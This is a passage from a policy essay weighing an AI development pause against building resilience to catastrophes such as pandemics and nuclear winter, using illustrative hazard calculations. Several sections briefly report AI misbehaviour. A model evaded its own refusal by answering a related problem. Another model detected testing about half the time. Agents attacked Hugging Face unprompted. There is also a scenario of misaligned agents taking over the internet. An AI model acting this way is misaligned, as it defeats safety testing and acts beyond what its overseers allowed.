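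There is far more time to build resilience if safety research is slow. With AI risk falling by 1% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%, resilience that halved the hazard would still justify a longer wait even if it took up to about 38 years to build. In Binder's own example, a ten-year lead time would lower the chance of success from 98.0% to 97.5%, still above the 96.7% without resilience.

A staffed refuge therefore matters only if AI is slow to arrive or people delay it for at least a decade. The same is mostly true of rebuilding manuals and training in lost trades, which are useful over generations. Respirators and food plans are a better choice for someone who does not know when AI will arrive. If the three dates in the table were equally likely, the food plans would give ten years of protection on average, compared with fewer than five for the refuge.

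### Does AI already in use make waiting more dangerous?

Binder's background hazard leaves out AI, but models already in use would still pose a risk during a pause, as they do in Gan's scenario. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that it would prolong the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that a more advanced system could have helped reduce. He expects the danger to grow as systems approach general AI, since such systems might help people make new biological weapons, direct swarms of drones, or disrupt politics badly enough to start a major war.

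The record of biological terrorism is reassuring, though perhaps only for a while. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites a count of 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. The attack with the most injuries was in Oregon in 1984, when a cult contaminated salad bars and made 751 people ill. Leigh concludes that attackers had the will but lacked the ability. AI could change that, because language models give people access to specialist knowledge and biological design tools help them with the engineering.

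Direct evidence that AI gives novices this ability is still weak. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a randomised trial comparing laboratory novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. The tasks resembled the steps in making a virus. Few novices in either group completed all the main tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly. This counts against the claim that the models of 2025 already enabled anyone to make such weapons, but the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

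The companies' own assessments give more reason to worry about skilled attackers. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards can also fail, as when SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question, then revealed the answer by solving a closely related problem.

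Cyberattacks have advanced further. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. According to Rodriguez, Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Most harm from cyberattacks would be recoverable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but the damage would be well under 1% of the world's yearly output. An attack would threaten permanent loss only if it did something like shut down power grids for months. Existing AI is more likely to raise the background risk of permanent loss through biological weapons.

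The next table illustrates this with invented figures. It starts from Binder's 0.1% a year and raises it by scaling up Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 0.033% a year. As before, AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year.

| Effect of AI already in use | Background hazard per year | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| Doubles the risk from engineered pandemics | 0.13% | 20 years | 96.1% |
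| Multiplies it tenfold for good | 0.4% | 10 years | 92.6% |
| Multiplies it tenfold, but defences cut the added risk by 30% a year | 0.4% at first | 23 years | 95.8% |

Building advanced AI at once would succeed 90% of the time, so waiting is better in every row. Haste would be the best policy only if existing AI raised the risk to more than thirty times Ord's figure and kept it there. If defences catch up, existing AI lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point and doesn't change the best date to build.

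The main disagreement is whether defences would catch up during a pause. Leigh argues in the lecture that the chance of extinction depends on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and rises when the first grows faster. A pause at the frontier would slow the growth of dangerous capability but not stop it, because existing models would get cheaper and copies of openly released ones would spread. Meanwhile, companies could patch software, and governments could buy respirators and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Patching can take days, whereas new vaccines and sensors take years, so the added danger would probably fall faster for cyberattacks than for pathogens.

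Bostrom's point is therefore a good reason to keep a late pause short, but it does little to justify hurrying before then. If systems close to general AI make the world more dangerous, reaching them sooner also starts that danger sooner. During an earlier delay, the world faces only the lower hazard that exists without them.

### Can today's AI speed up the defences?

AI could also shorten the lead times. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Vaccines and air filters are obvious candidates.

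OpenAI adopted the phrase on 29 May 2026, when it launched Rosalind Biodefense. The programme gives approved developers and government agencies access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI does not offer to the general public. The stated aim, in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is to give defenders a meaningful advantage. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is combining the model with its supercomputers to design medical countermeasures, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which plans to use it in screening altered enzymes.

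In the most concrete case, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using the model in its effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat. One target is the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which has no licensed vaccine. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda led WHO to declare an emergency on 17 May. The announcement covered access and plans but gave no results, so nobody yet knows how much time the model will save.

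Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late in a fast pandemic if nothing else slowed the spread. In the earlier example of a wildfire pandemic, the disease could reach most of humanity about two months after doctors recognised it. If respirators and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time from three days to 15, there would be only about a million cases when the vaccine arrived. So faster research makes a stock of respirators more valuable.

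AI helps most where people can check a result without collecting new data. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) contrast mathematics, where AI systems have recently produced new results, with medicine, where they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to require more real-world observations. They also note that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. Resilient food has the same limit. An AI system might work out how to convert a paper mill to make sugar, but somebody still has to convert one and run it. If a four-year pilot project takes one year to design and three to build and test, a model that made the design instant would save only one year.

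None of this requires superintelligence. Rodriguez argues that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people could still transform science and medicine with the existing ones. If she is right, a pause would remove little of this defensive benefit at first. The loss would grow as researchers ran out of uses for existing models, and nobody knows how soon that would happen.

The same tools can also help attackers. Leigh's examples are faster DNA synthesis and modelling, which improves the design of both vaccines and pathogens. Restricting access to a model like GPT-Rosalind helps defenders only as long as attackers lack something comparable.

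### Do they compete for money?

Resilience would cost very little compared with current spending on AI. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centres. That is about $83 million an hour. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend what each resilience measure would cost.

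| Measure | Estimated cost | Time to spend the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a loss of industry | $50 million | 36 minutes |
| Preparing resilient food | $100 million | 72 minutes |
| The same, if it costs ten times as much | $1 billion | 12 hours |
| Jebari's refuge for 150 people | $20 billion | 10 days |

Anthropic alone has made computing deals worth $500 billion, according to a critic's list reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A society that can spend this much on AI can also afford every measure in the table, so AI and resilience do not seriously compete for money.

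Different people control them, though. Company boards and their investors decide how much to spend on AI, and they expect to earn it back. Nobody earns much from a national plan for feeding people through a nuclear winter, so it depends on legislatures, farm ministries and a few donors. Leigh gives several reasons why they spend too little. Future generations can't vote or pay for their protection. Each country benefits from the others' safety measures and so hopes that they will pay. And voters notice when a government responds to a disaster, but not when it prevents one.

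This division weakens the case for calling resilience an alternative to hastening AI. An agriculture minister can fund seaweed trials but can't make an AI company wait, and a company that did wait would have no power to stop farmers feeding grain to cattle. Competition also pushes companies to move fast because, as Rodriguez explains, each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Resilience could still change what a government demands of AI companies if officials worried about other catastrophes and believed that food plans and shelters had reduced the danger.

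### What do funders mean by "AI resilience"?

The largest new source of money for resilience is AI. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake that Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts at about $130 billion. The foundation paid out only $7.6 million in 2024, but it plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" over the coming years.

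Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads this programme, defines AI resilience in *Resilience in the age of AI* as the institutions and safeguards society needs to limit AI's risks and get the most from its benefits. This is different from resilience in the sense of surviving a catastrophe and rebuilding. He compares it to fire brigades and building codes, and to the insulated wires and circuit breakers that made electricity safe. In his account, the technology arrives anyway and safety has to keep pace with it. The four initial areas he names are engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

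Food without sunlight, refuges and stores of knowledge are not among them, although he expects to add other areas later. The overlap is in biosecurity, where Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, including early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The OpenAI Foundation's work covers natural outbreaks as well as those that AI makes possible, and the same equipment would protect people during a long wait for advanced AI. By mid-2026 the foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Preparing resilient food would cost about 0.4% of the $25 billion.

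One of these grants gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its early-warning system. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, so its staff had to consider whether the money might soften their criticism. The grant pays for the detection team, not the team that tests models, and the testers published their concerns about GPT-5.5 while the grant was pending. Staff also worried that better detection might encourage AI companies to relax their safeguards or help them resist pressure to slow down, but judged that the direct benefit was larger. That seems right for this grant, which would help detect an outbreak sooner but would not stop one. A much larger programme would deserve closer scrutiny, because companies could use it to justify taking more risk.

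Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its budget for resilience also grows when investors expect AI to advance quickly. A strict international pause on AI might reduce the value of that stake just when people wanted protection during a long wait for advanced AI. Governments that planned such a pause would need to fund resilience themselves.

### Does the debate about slowing AI consider other dangers?

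In 2026 many of the people building AI began to ask for a slower pace. In July, Clark reports in his newsletter, more than 1,300 employees of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, cites two developments: AI systems had begun to speed up the creation of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

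Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argues that a slowdown now could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time to run AI companies more carefully, learn what happens inside models, and test them. He also wants more time for public debate. These uses would make AI safer, but they would not help people survive a nuclear winter.

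His follow-up essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He does not cite the chance of a nuclear war or an eruption during the delay as a reason. Other critics of a slowdown point to people who are dying now. In September, ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures. Resilience does little to answer this argument.

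Leaving out background risk is reasonable for a pause that short. At Binder's hazard rate, an 18-month pause adds about 0.15% to the chance of permanent ruin. If AI risk is 10%, the pause is worthwhile on the impersonal view if it lowers that risk by about 0.14 percentage points. Even with the tenfold increase in pandemic risk from existing AI, it would have to lower AI risk by only about half a percentage point. Halving the background hazard in time would lower these thresholds slightly, but Amodei expects a far larger gain from the extra safety work.

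One part of his plan does address other dangers. He proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The ban would lower the background hazard even if nobody slowed frontier AI development. The newspaper's main objection applies to the higher levels, because nobody outside a data centre can see whether its computers are training a new model or answering users' questions, whereas a satellite can count missiles.

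Background risk would matter more if a pause of a year or two were too short. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good management and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. If he is right, AI risk would fall slowly and the best wait could last decades. Governments would then want resilient food factories, detection networks and perhaps refuges long before the wait ended, and they would have to start building the slowest of these while most people still expected a short pause.
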